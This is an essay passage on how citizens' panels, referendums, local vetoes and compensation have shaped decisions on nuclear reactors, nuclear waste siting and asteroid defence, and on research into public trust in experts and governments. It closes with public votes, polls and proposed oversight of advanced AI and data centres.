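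They may be right about the comments, but this doesn't show that the order of presentations changed the vote. The late appeal came from the side that lost, so if it moved votes, the majority for finishing the reactors would have been larger without it. Many of the comments also have another explanation. Participants mentioned compensation for residents 71 times when asked what the government should do if it cancelled the reactors, but only 19 times when asked what it should do if it finished them. Some were probably thinking of the jobs and payments the area would lose.

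Supporters of the reactors also complained that Moon had put pressure on the panel by stopping construction before it met. A journalist who supported Moon's energy policy argues in The Dissolve that Moon should have kept his promise instead of passing the decision to others. The journalist also criticises the anti-nuclear campaigners for talking about the achievements of foreign countries while the other side talked about Koreans who would lose their livelihoods. One participant who agreed with the campaigners complained that one of their experts was aggressive.

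Construction resumed, as the panel had advised. The panel had also advised reducing nuclear power, but Moon's successor abandoned that policy in 2022. By January 2026, 70 per cent of South Koreans wanted the government to go ahead with its planned new plants, according to a poll reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*.

### South Australia's nuclear waste jury

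In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended that South Australia pursue a plan to store and dispose of other countries' used nuclear fuel. The inquiry took a year and cost 7.2 million Australian dollars. The commission estimated that the business could bring in $100 billion more than it cost. The state's premier, Jay Weatherill, then ordered a public consultation, including two citizens' juries.

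The first jury, with about 50 members, chose the parts of the commission's report that the state most needed to discuss, and its members were generally happy with how it went. The second had 350 members according to news reports, but 328 according to Carson (2017), *Learnings from South Australia’s Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*. Carson was research director of the newDemocracy Foundation, which helped organise the jury. The jurors met for six days over three weekends in October and November to decide under what conditions, if any, the state could accept other countries' nuclear waste.

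Two-thirds of the jury rejected the idea "under any circumstances", and the other third supported pursuing it on certain conditions. InDaily's *Nuclear citizens’ jury* summarises the majority's reasons:

- **Consent.** Aboriginal elders had said no, and the majority thought the government should stop ignoring them. Weatherill had said on national television that the plan would not go ahead without the explicit consent of the traditional owners of the land.
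- **Economics.** The forecast income depended on winning most of a world market that did not yet exist, at a price no customer had agreed to pay.
- **Trust.** The report listed past government failures, including the collapse of the State Bank in 1991 and problems with building a new hospital in Adelaide.
- **Safety.** Jurors pointed to lax standards at a uranium mine and a treatment plant that had both closed in the early 1960s.

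The jury had serious problems. Manning (2016) describes in *Inside the ‘chaos’ and ‘bias’ of the citizens’ jury* how its members chose their own witnesses. Each member received five stickers to place beside names on a list of about 200, 40 of which had no description. The vote produced no economist who could explain the commission's financial model, so the organisers added one. He had 12 minutes to speak, while economists who opposed the plan had more than 100. Manning, a political scientist who gave evidence to the jury, wanted the government to keep investigating the plan.

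Carson accepts some of the criticism. Some opponents wore red dots on their name tags to show they would vote no, and about 30 comments from jurors described feeling intimidated. According to Barry, members of the majority heckled when the minority presented its own report. Carson also blames the government, whose publicity material seemed to promote the plan and made jurors suspect that the government had already decided. She thinks the consultation needed two years, but the organisers had six months.

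It is hard to tell whether the evidence persuaded the jurors or many had arrived opposed. A statewide survey found 43 per cent in favour of pursuing the plan, 37 per cent against and 20 per cent undecided, according to World Nuclear News' *Discussions to continue on South Australian waste disposal* (2016). Even if every undecided person had opposed the plan, opposition would have reached only 57 per cent, compared with 67 per cent of the jury. With more than 300 jurors, chance is unlikely to explain that gap. Either some supporters changed their minds or opponents were more willing to give up three weekends. Carson writes that the jury was largely free of such biases, but the organisers had matched the jurors to the population only on characteristics such as age, not on their views of nuclear waste.

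The plan lost its political support within days. On 11 November, opposition leader Steven Marshall said his party would no longer back it. The head of the state's main business group told InDaily (*DUMPED*, 2016), "Between the Liberals and the citizens’ jury, the thing is dead."

Weatherill tried to save the plan by proposing a referendum. On 14 November he said that the people should decide, not the political parties, and that the local Aboriginal community would have a veto even if the state voted yes. But he also said he would hold a vote only if both main parties supported the plan, and repeated this the next day in the Parliament of South Australia (2016). This meant Marshall could prevent the referendum by withholding his support. Nick Xenophon, a senator from the state, said a referendum was pointless without support from both parties, according to Green Left's *SA Premier urges referendum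 on unpopular nuclear waste*. In June 2017, Weatherill gave up both the plan and the vote, as The New Daily's *Weatherill rejects SA nuclear-waste dump plan once and for all* (2017) reported. Nobody therefore knows whether the wider public would have agreed with the jury.

### Why the two nuclear panels disagreed

The South Korean panel approved a nuclear project and the South Australian panel rejected one, each against the wishes of the head of its government.

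One difference was that South Korea had already spent a lot of money on its reactors. The journalist in The Dissolve accuses the panel of the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of money already spent. But there may be good reason to finish a half-built reactor even without this mistake. If a reactor costs 100 to build and would bring benefits worth 80, it isn't worth starting. Once 29 has been spent, though, finishing it costs only another 71, which is less than the benefits. A South Korean could consistently vote to finish these two reactors and build no more. South Australia had spent money only on inquiries and consultation, so refusing cost it little apart from a hoped-for income.

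The questions were also different. Moon's committee asked about two particular reactors, and a separate question let participants say they wanted less nuclear power in future. South Australia's jurors had to set conditions for a project with no site, customers or agreed price. According to Carson, the speakers on the first day explained how the royal commission had worked instead of what the government would build. In its report, the jury gave a lack of information as one reason for saying no.

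The issue of Aboriginal consent had no equivalent in South Korea. Britain tested nuclear weapons in South Australia in the 1950s and 1960s, and Aboriginal land there is still contaminated. Once Weatherill had promised to respect the traditional owners' wishes, jurors who believed the owners opposed the plan had a reason to reject it whatever the economists said. Carson believes only four jurors were Indigenous, so most of the majority were deferring to a group they did not belong to. Manning objects that the jury heard only one Aboriginal viewpoint, and he was told that the juror who presented the minority's report was Aboriginal.

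The panels also differed in how much reason they had to trust their sponsors. Moon had campaigned against the reactors, so South Koreans who voted to finish them had little reason to suspect that he had set up the panel to get that answer. Many South Australian jurors thought their government wanted approval and was using them to get it.

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but the money already spent and the promise about Aboriginal consent seem the most important, because each would have given people a good reason to vote as they did even if the discussions had been perfectly fair.

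### NASA's forums on asteroids

Organised campaigners made deliberation harder in both countries. In November 2014, NASA tried deliberation on a danger that had no organised campaign around it. It paid for day-long forums in Phoenix and Boston on how to find, deflect and explore asteroids that might hit the Earth. A network of universities, science museums and policy groups called ECAST ran the forums and chose just under 200 people from a pool of volunteers to reflect the local population.

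A large asteroid is a natural danger that could kill billions of people, but defending against one may require dangerous technology. One method uses nuclear explosives. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

Participants compared ways to respond to imaginary asteroids, from evacuating people to hitting the asteroid with a spacecraft. They also discussed whether a real mission should capture a whole small asteroid or pick up a boulder from a larger one. Most preferred the boulder design, partly because it would also test a way of deflecting asteroids. NASA chose that design in March 2015.

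The forums may have had little to do with NASA's choice, since the agency's engineers had their own reasons for preferring the boulder, such as the technologies the mission would test. The US government cancelled the mission in 2017. The forums suggest that ordinary people can discuss an unfamiliar and frightening danger calmly. But their task was easier than the one in South Australia, because participants did not have to choose a site, protect their neighbours or defend a party.

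### How often panels change minds and policies

Panel members usually learn something. When a later South Korean panel considered what to do with used nuclear fuel, the share of correct answers to questions about energy imports rose from 48.2 to 68.5 per cent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"*.

Many participants also change their opinions, and researchers have checked whether they do so for bad reasons. In 2022, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and colleagues published an analysis of 21 deliberative polls. They looked for three problems in the small groups: members becoming more alike, moving towards extremes, or adopting the views of richer and better-educated members. None of these happened routinely. Fishkin developed deliberative polling, so other researchers should repeat the analysis. The finding also applies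 only to groups with trained moderators and balanced materials, so we can infer little from it about a jury whose members chose the witnesses and wore badges.

Participants' ratings of a panel are a poor guide to whether it changed their minds. At 15 Citizens' Initiative Reviews in the United States between 2010 and 2018, members who rated the process highly also tended to rate its results highly, but their ratings of the process were less closely linked to changes in their opinions.

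The quality of a panel's advice is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had done something else. In 2002 Thomas Beierle, an American policy researcher, published a review of 239 cases of public involvement in environmental decisions. He found evidence in most of them that participants had improved the decision or contributed new information and ideas, and more intensive processes tended to do better. But he relied on case studies by other people, and many of the participants represented interest groups. His review is good evidence that involving the public does not usually make decisions worse, but it is weaker evidence about panels chosen by lot or dangers as rare as a reactor accident.

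The most widely quoted figures on how governments respond to panels' advice come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Its 2020 report *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* collected 289 examples of panels and similar processes. Among the cases with information on implementation, governments had carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters, and none in about one in nine.

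The OECD knew how much of the advice governments had carried out in only 55 of the 289 cases. In 76 per cent of those 55, governments carried out more than half of it. The true share is probably lower, because governments that act on advice have more reason to keep a record of it. If governments ignored most of the advice in all the other cases, the share would be about 15 per cent.

Governments also choose which advice to follow. The political scientists Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues tracked 571 proposals from local participation schemes in Spain. Officials were less likely to carry out a proposal if it was expensive or challenged existing policy. Proposals about dangerous technologies are often expensive and challenge existing policy, so the OECD's average may be too optimistic for them.

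A government that follows advice may have been planning to do the same thing anyway. South Korea's panel is unusual because Moon had promised voters the opposite of what it recommended. But he may have welcomed a way out of that promise, which had become expensive and unpopular.

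## Whether being asked makes people trust the decision

A government can follow a panel's advice and still fail to convince people outside it. Researchers have used surveys and experiments to find out whether giving people a say makes them trust the result. Several countries have also tested this in practice while searching for places to bury nuclear waste.

### Trust in scientists, governments and technology companies

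Most people trust scientists fairly well. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. About 78 per cent of respondents thought scientists were qualified to do important research and 57 per cent thought most of them were honest, but only 42 per cent thought they paid attention to other people's views.

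According to the University of Zurich, 52 per cent of respondents wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy, 21 per cent disagreed, and most of the rest chose the middle of the scale. The survey did not ask whether scientists should make the decisions themselves. It also counted historians and economists as scientists, so the answers are weak evidence of what people think about reactor engineers or virologists in particular.

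People trust governments less. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that across 33 countries, on average 40 per cent of people trusted their national government and 43 per cent had little or no trust in it. Confidence was lower for distant and unfamiliar problems. In the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026), 51 per cent expected their government to be ready to protect lives in a large emergency, 42 per cent expected it to regulate new technologies appropriately, and 34 per cent thought it balanced the interests of present and future generations well.

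In the United States, which did not take part, a separate survey with the same question found that 27 per cent trusted the federal government (Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*). Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent a year earlier. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which trust in technology companies fell by 3 percentage points worldwide. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. The equivalent figure for companies was 59 per cent in both years (Pew Research Center, 2026).

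The OECD surveys offer some support to both sides of the dispute. Only 31 per cent of people felt that people like them had a say in what the government does, and those who did were much more likely to trust it (OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026)). But people who thought the government used the best available evidence were also 6 percentage points more likely to trust it than otherwise similar people who did not. Neither result shows what causes trust. For example, an election win may lead the winning party's supporters to feel heard, think well of the government's evidence and trust it.

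### Slovic's claim that trust is fragile

Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. If so, a government can't count on winning it back after a mistake. He thought fights over risk were a side effect of participatory democracy rather than a result of public ignorance, and that social and technological changes that destroy trust made them worse.

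Slovic and his colleagues tested the claim by giving 103 people 45 short pieces of news about a nuclear power plant and asking how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Some of the news was good, such as the plant keeping careful records, and some was bad, such as officials lying to the government. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalysed the answers on a scale of up to 7 points in either direction. Bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points, and good news raised it by 3.07.

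The difference is clear but smaller than Slovic's description of trust destroyed "in an instant" suggests. If the effects simply added up, three pieces of good news would almost make up for two pieces of bad news. Of the good news, a local board with the authority to close the plant raised trust most. A local board that could only advise raised it less, and regular public hearings ranked much lower.

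Later studies found that much of the asymmetry depends on what people already think. Eiser and White gave people similar news about nuclear power and the drug industry, which people disliked less. Bad news had more effect for nuclear power, but good news had more effect for the drug industry. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, a few years after BSE had discredited official assurances about beef. People with firm opinions on either side interpreted the news to fit those opinions. Among undecided people, who often settle a close referendum, bad news still had more effect than good news.

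Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. Distrust can therefore last for the same reason that trust can. Eiser and his colleagues happened to survey people living about 16 kilometres from a nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident, and questioned them again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

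The effect of news on trust also depends on whether it concerns a single event or a standing policy. White and Eiser (2005) compared the two in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*. In their experiment on nuclear power, a bad event lowered trust by 1.55 points on a 3-point scale, while a good event raised it by 0.83. Bad and good policies had almost equal effects, at 1.68 and 1.69 points respectively. A regulator that wants more trust would therefore do better to adopt a rule that binds it in future than to publicise a successful inspection.

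Most of these studies asked people to imagine how they would react, but in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023) had 286 students play a game where they chose whether to trust others with money. Among the students who learned about the risks from experience, bad information again had a greater effect than good information. Slovic was probably right that bad events weigh more than good ones, but trust is harder to damage than he thought, especially trust in institutions that people already like.

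### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Scientists first told sheep farmers there was nothing to worry about. In June the government banned them from moving or slaughtering sheep in the affected area and said the ban would last three weeks. The scientists expected the contamination to fall quickly because clay soils bind caesium, but the hills are mostly acid peat, where grass kept absorbing it and the sheep kept eating the grass. The ban became indefinite, and restrictions on the last Cumbrian farms did not end until 2012.

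The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers for *Misunderstood misunderstanding*. Many had lost faith in the scientists after watching them make a confident prediction, get it wrong, and then sound just as confident about the next one. Their distrust did not come from a failure to understand radiation. Some officials suggested feeding the lambs straw, which hill farmers knew the lambs would not eat. When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether a mineral would bind the caesium, farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in pens and that the results would mean little. The scientists ignored them and later gave up the experiment.

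Farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists said the caesium's radioactive "fingerprint" showed that it came from Chernobyl. They later found that only about half of it did, and that the rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

Wynne (2008) has long criticised the deficit model, the assumption that people distrust science because they don't know enough about it. In Cumbria, a better leaflet about caesium would not have helped, because it would have contained the scientists' mistake. The farmers had knowledge the scientists lacked, and were judging the scientists on their conduct. Collins and Pinch (2014), in *The science of the lambs*, quote a local farmers' representative who welcomed an admission of ignorance: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps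 there's hope for the future!"

Wynne went further and argued that people's trust in experts depends on their social relationships and identities. He thought the farmers were also defending a way of life that the scientists did not recognise. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, accepts that the official advice was wrong and that scientists ignored the farmers, but questions whether social identity adds much to the explanation. Even if the review is right, consulting the farmers would have produced a better experiment, whether or not it made anyone feel respected. The case is less helpful for judging a vote or a citizens' panel, because few members of the public know as much about reactors or viruses as these farmers knew about sheep.

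### Winners, losers and the way of deciding

People tend to approve of a procedure that gives them what they want, so researchers testing whether asking people makes them accept a decision have to compare those who lost under one procedure with those who lost under another.

An invented example shows why. Suppose people rate how far they accept a decision on a scale from 0 to 10. After a referendum, winners (those who got the outcome they wanted) give it 8 and losers 4. After a committee's decision, winners give it 7.5 and losers 3. The referendum raises winners' ratings by half a point and losers' by a full point, but winning raises ratings by at least 4 points under either procedure. Now suppose 70 per cent of people get their way in the referendum but only 50 per cent do with the committee. The average rating is then 6.8 for the referendum and 5.25 for the committee. More than half of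 that 1.55-point gap arises because the referendum gave more people the outcome they wanted.

In an online experiment in Germany, published in 2016, Emanuel Towfigh, Sebastian Goerg and colleagues had participants read about political decisions made by referendum, by a party in parliament or by a committee of experts. On issues they considered important, participants accepted decisions more readily when they came from a referendum, especially if they disagreed with the result. On issues they cared little about, the procedure made no difference. Many people would consider a nearby reactor important, so these results favour deciding on one by referendum.

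The political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues in Sweden are more doubtful. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), they combined many experiments, some with imaginary decisions and some with real ones. Fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but getting the result they wanted mattered far more. They concluded that governments can gain little acceptance by changing how they decide. In an earlier experiment with Swedish school students, some of the same researchers found that voting directly on a decision made it seem more legitimate, while discussing it in the group had little effect.

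Field experiments have found that people are more satisfied with a decision when they vote on it directly. The economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects, such as roads and wells, either at a meeting of representatives or by a vote of all adults. Residents of the villages that voted were far more satisfied, expected more benefit and said they were more willing to contribute. Both groups of villages chose much the same projects, so most of the gain must have come from the vote itself. In a similar experiment in 250 Afghan villages, voting also raised satisfaction, but it reduced the local elite's influence over the choice as well, so some people may have been happier because they got a better project.

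The Indonesian villagers were choosing among benefits, and those whose favourite project lost still got a road, whereas people who lose a vote on a reactor may have to live beside one. Esaiasson's results are therefore probably a better guide to how those people would feel, although no experiment has exposed participants to that much risk.

Citizens' panels also leave out nearly everyone affected by the decision. In a Belgian survey experiment, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere found that a panel could raise support for the political system if politicians adopted its proposals. If politicians rejected them, support was lower than with no panel at all. A government unwilling to follow a panel's advice may therefore lose trust by asking for it.

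### Where to put nuclear waste

Used nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most specialists want to bury it deep underground. Almost everyone benefits from a safe repository, but one community has to host it. Finland, Sweden and Canada let possible hosts refuse, while the United States overruled one that did.

A 1987 law gave any Finnish municipality an absolute veto over a nuclear facility on its land. Posiva, a company owned by the country's nuclear utilities, investigated four possible sites for a repository and chose Eurajoki, on the west coast, which already had two reactors. Eurajoki's council agreed in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7, and parliament confirmed the choice the following year by 159 to 3. Construction began in 2016.

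In Sweden, drilling teams met protesters at several sites in the 1980s. The industry's waste company, SKB, then began asking municipalities to volunteer for studies. Two northern municipalities, Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997, held referendums on whether to let the studies continue. Both voted no, and SKB left. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. Östhammar's council approved the repository in 2020, and the national government followed in 2022. Swedish law would have let the government override the municipality in some circumstances, but it did not need to.

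In 2010 Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization invited communities to come forward as possible hosts for a nuclear waste repository, and 22 did. By 2024 two areas of Ontario remained. That October, the farming municipality of South Bruce voted in favour of hosting by 1,604 to 1,526, so the result would have been reversed if 40 yes voters had voted no. The organisation chose the other area, in the north-west of the province, after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed to continue. This kind of process still depends on somebody deciding which communities count as hosts. Another Indigenous community, Eagle Lake First Nation, went to court because it considered the site part of its own territory and nobody had sought its consent.

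The American government first planned to compare several sites, but in 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants and a long history of nuclear weapons tests. Nevada's governor formally objected in 2002 and Congress overrode him, both as the law allowed. The state fought the project in the courts and in Congress until the Obama administration stopped it in 2010. The government had spent about $15 billion, and the site has never received any waste.

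The contrast suggests that a right to refuse helps, but it may help by finding willing communities rather than by making people more trusting. If only one community in ten would ever accept a repository, a search that reached 22 communities would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that would (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90), even if nobody changed their mind. Eurajoki and Östhammar both already had nuclear plants, so many residents worked in the industry or knew someone who did. A right to refuse also isn't always necessary. In the United States, a repository for military nuclear waste opened in New Mexico in 1999 without a binding state veto, helped by strong support in the nearby town of Carlsbad.

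But a veto also changes how a company behaves. SKB had to answer questions from a council that could end the project, while the Department of Energy needed only a majority in Congress, where Nevada had few votes. Slovic likewise found that a local board with the power to close a plant raised trust more than anything else on his list.

### Offering money

Offering residents money to accept a nuclear waste repository can reduce their support for it, though an economist might expect the opposite. In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for low- and medium-level nuclear waste, and 50.8 per cent said they would vote to accept the repository. When the researchers repeated the question with an offer of yearly compensation for every resident, ranging from about $2,000 to more than $6,000,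 support fell to 24.6 per cent. They then offered more money to those who had refused, and only one person accepted.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many residents had been willing to host the waste as a civic duty, and that payment turned this duty into a business deal they did not like. When the researchers asked about another explanation, that a large offer made the waste store seem more dangerous, few respondents agreed. People may also have refused to avoid looking bribed into changing their minds, since they had answered the same question without the money moments earlier.

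Real decisions have turned out differently. In 1994, with compensation on offer, Wolfenschiessen's voters accepted the nuclear waste store. The canton of Nidwalden, which also had to agree, rejected it by about 52 per cent to 48 in 1995, and rejected a smaller first step in 2002. The Swiss parliament then abolished the cantons' veto over such projects, though voters can still demand a national referendum.

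Finland, Sweden and Canada also used money. Posiva helped Eurajoki pay for a new home for elderly people. SKB and its owners agreed to invest up to 2 billion kronor in the two Swedish finalists, with three-quarters going to the municipality that did not get the repository, so most of the money was not a payment for accepting the waste. Ignace's agreement is worth about 170 million Canadian dollars over several decades. In each case the money went to communities as a whole and their councils negotiated the terms, whereas the Swiss survey offered fixed payments to individuals. That may explain the difference, but a hypothetical survey and a few negotiations cannot prove it.

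### Participation for show

The American planner Sherry Arnstein warned in 1969 that officials could use participation to get consent without giving up any power. Her "ladder" of citizen participation had eight rungs. The bottom two were manipulation and "therapy", in which officials try to cure people of their objections. The next three were informing, consulting and placating people, which she called tokenism because officials remained free to ignore what they heard. Only the top three, from partnership to citizen control, gave people real power.

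An experiment published in 1990 shows that her worry was reasonable. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a scheduling task with a target set by the experimenter. Some students could give their opinion before he set the target, some only after he had told them it would not change, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process was fairest, but those who spoke too late to have any influence still thought it fairer than those who had no chance to speak. A government could therefore make some people feel better about a reactor it had already decided to build by holding hearings on it. This does not always work, and many members of South Australia's nuclear waste jury turned against their government because they suspected it had already made its decision.

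In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that governments and companies should aim to be trustworthy rather than to win more trust, since people who trust a swindler would be better off trusting less. Being trustworthy means being competent, honest and reliable, and institutions should give people the evidence they need to judge whether an institution meets that standard.

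O'Neill also doubted that publishing more information would be enough, since a company can release thousands of pages that nobody outside it can assess. People need information that can be checked and someone able to check it. This matters most for dangers that other people control. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* (2026) points out that people exposed to such a danger depend on regulators, employers and experts to keep it within acceptable limits.

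While Sweden was planning its repository for spent nuclear fuel, a fund that the nuclear industry pays into gave municipalities, and for many years environmental groups, money to hire their own experts. Researchers in Stockholm argued that the copper canisters for the fuel might corrode faster than SKB, the company planning the repository, expected. In January 2018 an environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository without better evidence about the canisters. SKB did more work, the radiation safety regulator judged it sufficient, and Östhammar's council voted afterwards. Some critics remain unconvinced, but residents who could not assess copper corrosion themselves had seen a court take the objection seriously and delay the project because of it.

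O'Neill's advice is harder to follow when people have already stopped listening. Cvetkovich and colleagues found that distrustful people discount good news, so a regulator could reform itself thoroughly and get little credit for years. During that time a sound repository might remain unbuilt, leaving the fuel in pools and casks beside the reactors. Giving residents a veto would not remove their distrust, but it would let them agree to a project without having to assume the regulator means well.

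## How the dispute is playing out over advanced AI

Finnish law lets a single municipality refuse a nuclear waste repository. Some campaigners want the public to have a similar right to refuse superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a prohibition on developing it until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as different as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

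### What would count as consensus and buy-in

The statement gives no way to measure either condition. A survey could measure scientific consensus, but somebody would have to decide whose opinions count, and many of the people who understand the systems best work for the companies that sell them. In 2023 the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5 per cent, which suggests that the field was far from agreeing that superintelligence would be safe.

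Experts can seriously disagree even when most people would say they have reached a broad consensus. Suppose 95 per cent of researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and the other 5 per cent put it at 1 in 5. The average estimate is about 1 in 90, and somebody would have to decide whether to ignore the pessimists. In the Delphi study of AI risks, specialists differed most over how likely the worst outcomes were.

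Public buy-in could mean a majority in opinion polls, a vote in favour at a referendum or the approval of a citizens' panel, and "strong" could mean 55 per cent or 75 per cent. The statement does not say which country's public has to agree. If each country decides for itself, the one most willing to proceed may in effect decide for all the others.

If scientists and the public disagree, the prohibition stays, so each group has a veto. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition well, but under the second the public could keep refusing a system that scientists had agreed was safe, perhaps because it would put people out of work.

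A double veto protects people better if the public makes up its own mind than if it defers to scientists. Suppose a system is unsafe, scientists wrongly agree that it is safe 10 per cent of the time, and the public wrongly accepts it 30 per cent of the time. If these mistakes are independent, both happen 3 per cent of the time. If the public accepts whatever scientists agree is safe, the figure is 10 per cent, and the public's veto adds no protection. People who think nobody should be exposed to danger without their consent would still want the public to have a veto.

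The double veto can also keep a safe system prohibited. Suppose scientists recognise a safe system as safe 80 per cent of the time and the public accepts it 70 per cent of the time. If the two judgments are independent, the prohibition would end only 56 per cent of the time.

### Two Californian initiatives

In December 2025, a Californian, Alexander Oldham, filed two ballot initiatives on AI oversight. According to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, the first would have created a commission of seven appointed members with specified expertise. The commission could have licensed, audited and fined large AI companies, and stopped a company from expanding a system's capabilities if its safety plan was inadequate. The second would have created a similar commission for AI companies that are non-profits or are legally committed to the public benefit, according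 to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*.

Each initiative needed 546,651 valid signatures. The state cleared both initiatives for signature gathering in early February 2026, and Oldham withdrew them on 26 February. Three weeks was too short to show whether Californians would have signed, so their withdrawal is not evidence of what Californians think about AI.

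Under the proposals, voters would have chosen whether to have a regulator and what powers to give it, and specialists would then have decided on particular systems. The proposals therefore belonged partly to each side of the dispute over who should decide, and were close to the arrangement Cairns suggests, in which the public controls the general rule and experts apply it. A mistake in the rule would have been hard to correct, as with other Californian laws passed by initiative.

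### Votes on data centres

Many American towns and counties voted in 2026 on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November, the side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of 41 local measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses. They defeated 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments.

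These results are less sweeping than they look. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio, including four in the town of Wilmington, and nine nationwide were nonbinding. Opponents organise votes where somebody wants to build a data centre, so the places that voted were not a random sample. The voters' main concerns were electricity bills, land use, local control and the economy, according to Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. A person could vote for a ban without an opinion on whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

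A local ban may also do little about a catastrophic danger. When Key Haven's residents refused genetically modified mosquitoes, the company released them on other islands. An AI company that cannot build in one town can likewise build in another, and a dangerous model would threaten the first town just as much wherever the company trained it.

Two of the measures gave residents a lasting say over future projects. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires one if a data centre on a particular site would cost more than $450 million. Both rules resemble the local veto over nuclear plants that Swiss voters narrowly rejected in 1979. If many more places adopted them, the cost and delay could slow AI development as a whole, whatever the voters'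 reasons.

### Polls and their wording

The Future of Life Institute released a national poll with its statement. Only 5 per cent of Americans supported the current unregulated development, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose unregulated development, which would include people with no opinion and people who want superintelligence as long as the government regulates it.

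The institute paid for the poll and chose its questions and headline. It also campaigns for the prohibition, so it had an interest in the result, though this does not make the answers false. The 64 per cent figure shows better than Tegmark's 95 per cent how many people shared the institute's position.

Inquire, a Republican pollster's firm, found similar support in October 2026 when it surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* that 67 per cent in each state said the country should pass "reasonable" AI safety measures even if it was not always first in the AI race. About a quarter preferred to put innovation first with fewer rules. Republicans also preferred safety measures, by 50 per cent to 39 in Iowa and 56 to 38 in Ohio. Support for government safety tests before a model's release was 85 per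 cent in Iowa and 87 per cent in Ohio.

Few people would say they oppose reasonable measures, and "not always first" is a mild way to describe falling behind China. Inquire's memo also told candidates they would benefit from supporting "common-sense safety measures", and it did not name the work's funder. The support from both parties is still informative because the same respondents were split on AI itself, with Republicans viewing it more favourably than Democrats.

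Poll respondents, unlike referendum voters, have heard no campaign. The proposal put to them usually has no price or penalties attached, and nothing happens as a result of their answers. If people voted against their stated views as often as San Diego's voters did on renewable energy in 2008 (36 per cent of supporters and about 13 per cent of opponents), support for the prohibition would fall from the institute's 64 per cent to about 46 per cent (0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.13 ≈ 0.46), and it would lose.

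That calculation uses figures from one measure in one city, and a real campaign could just as well raise support. But the same uncertainty applies to any poll that campaigners present as the public's decision. Polls also predicted that Austrians would vote to start their reactor, but a majority voted against it.

### International expert panels

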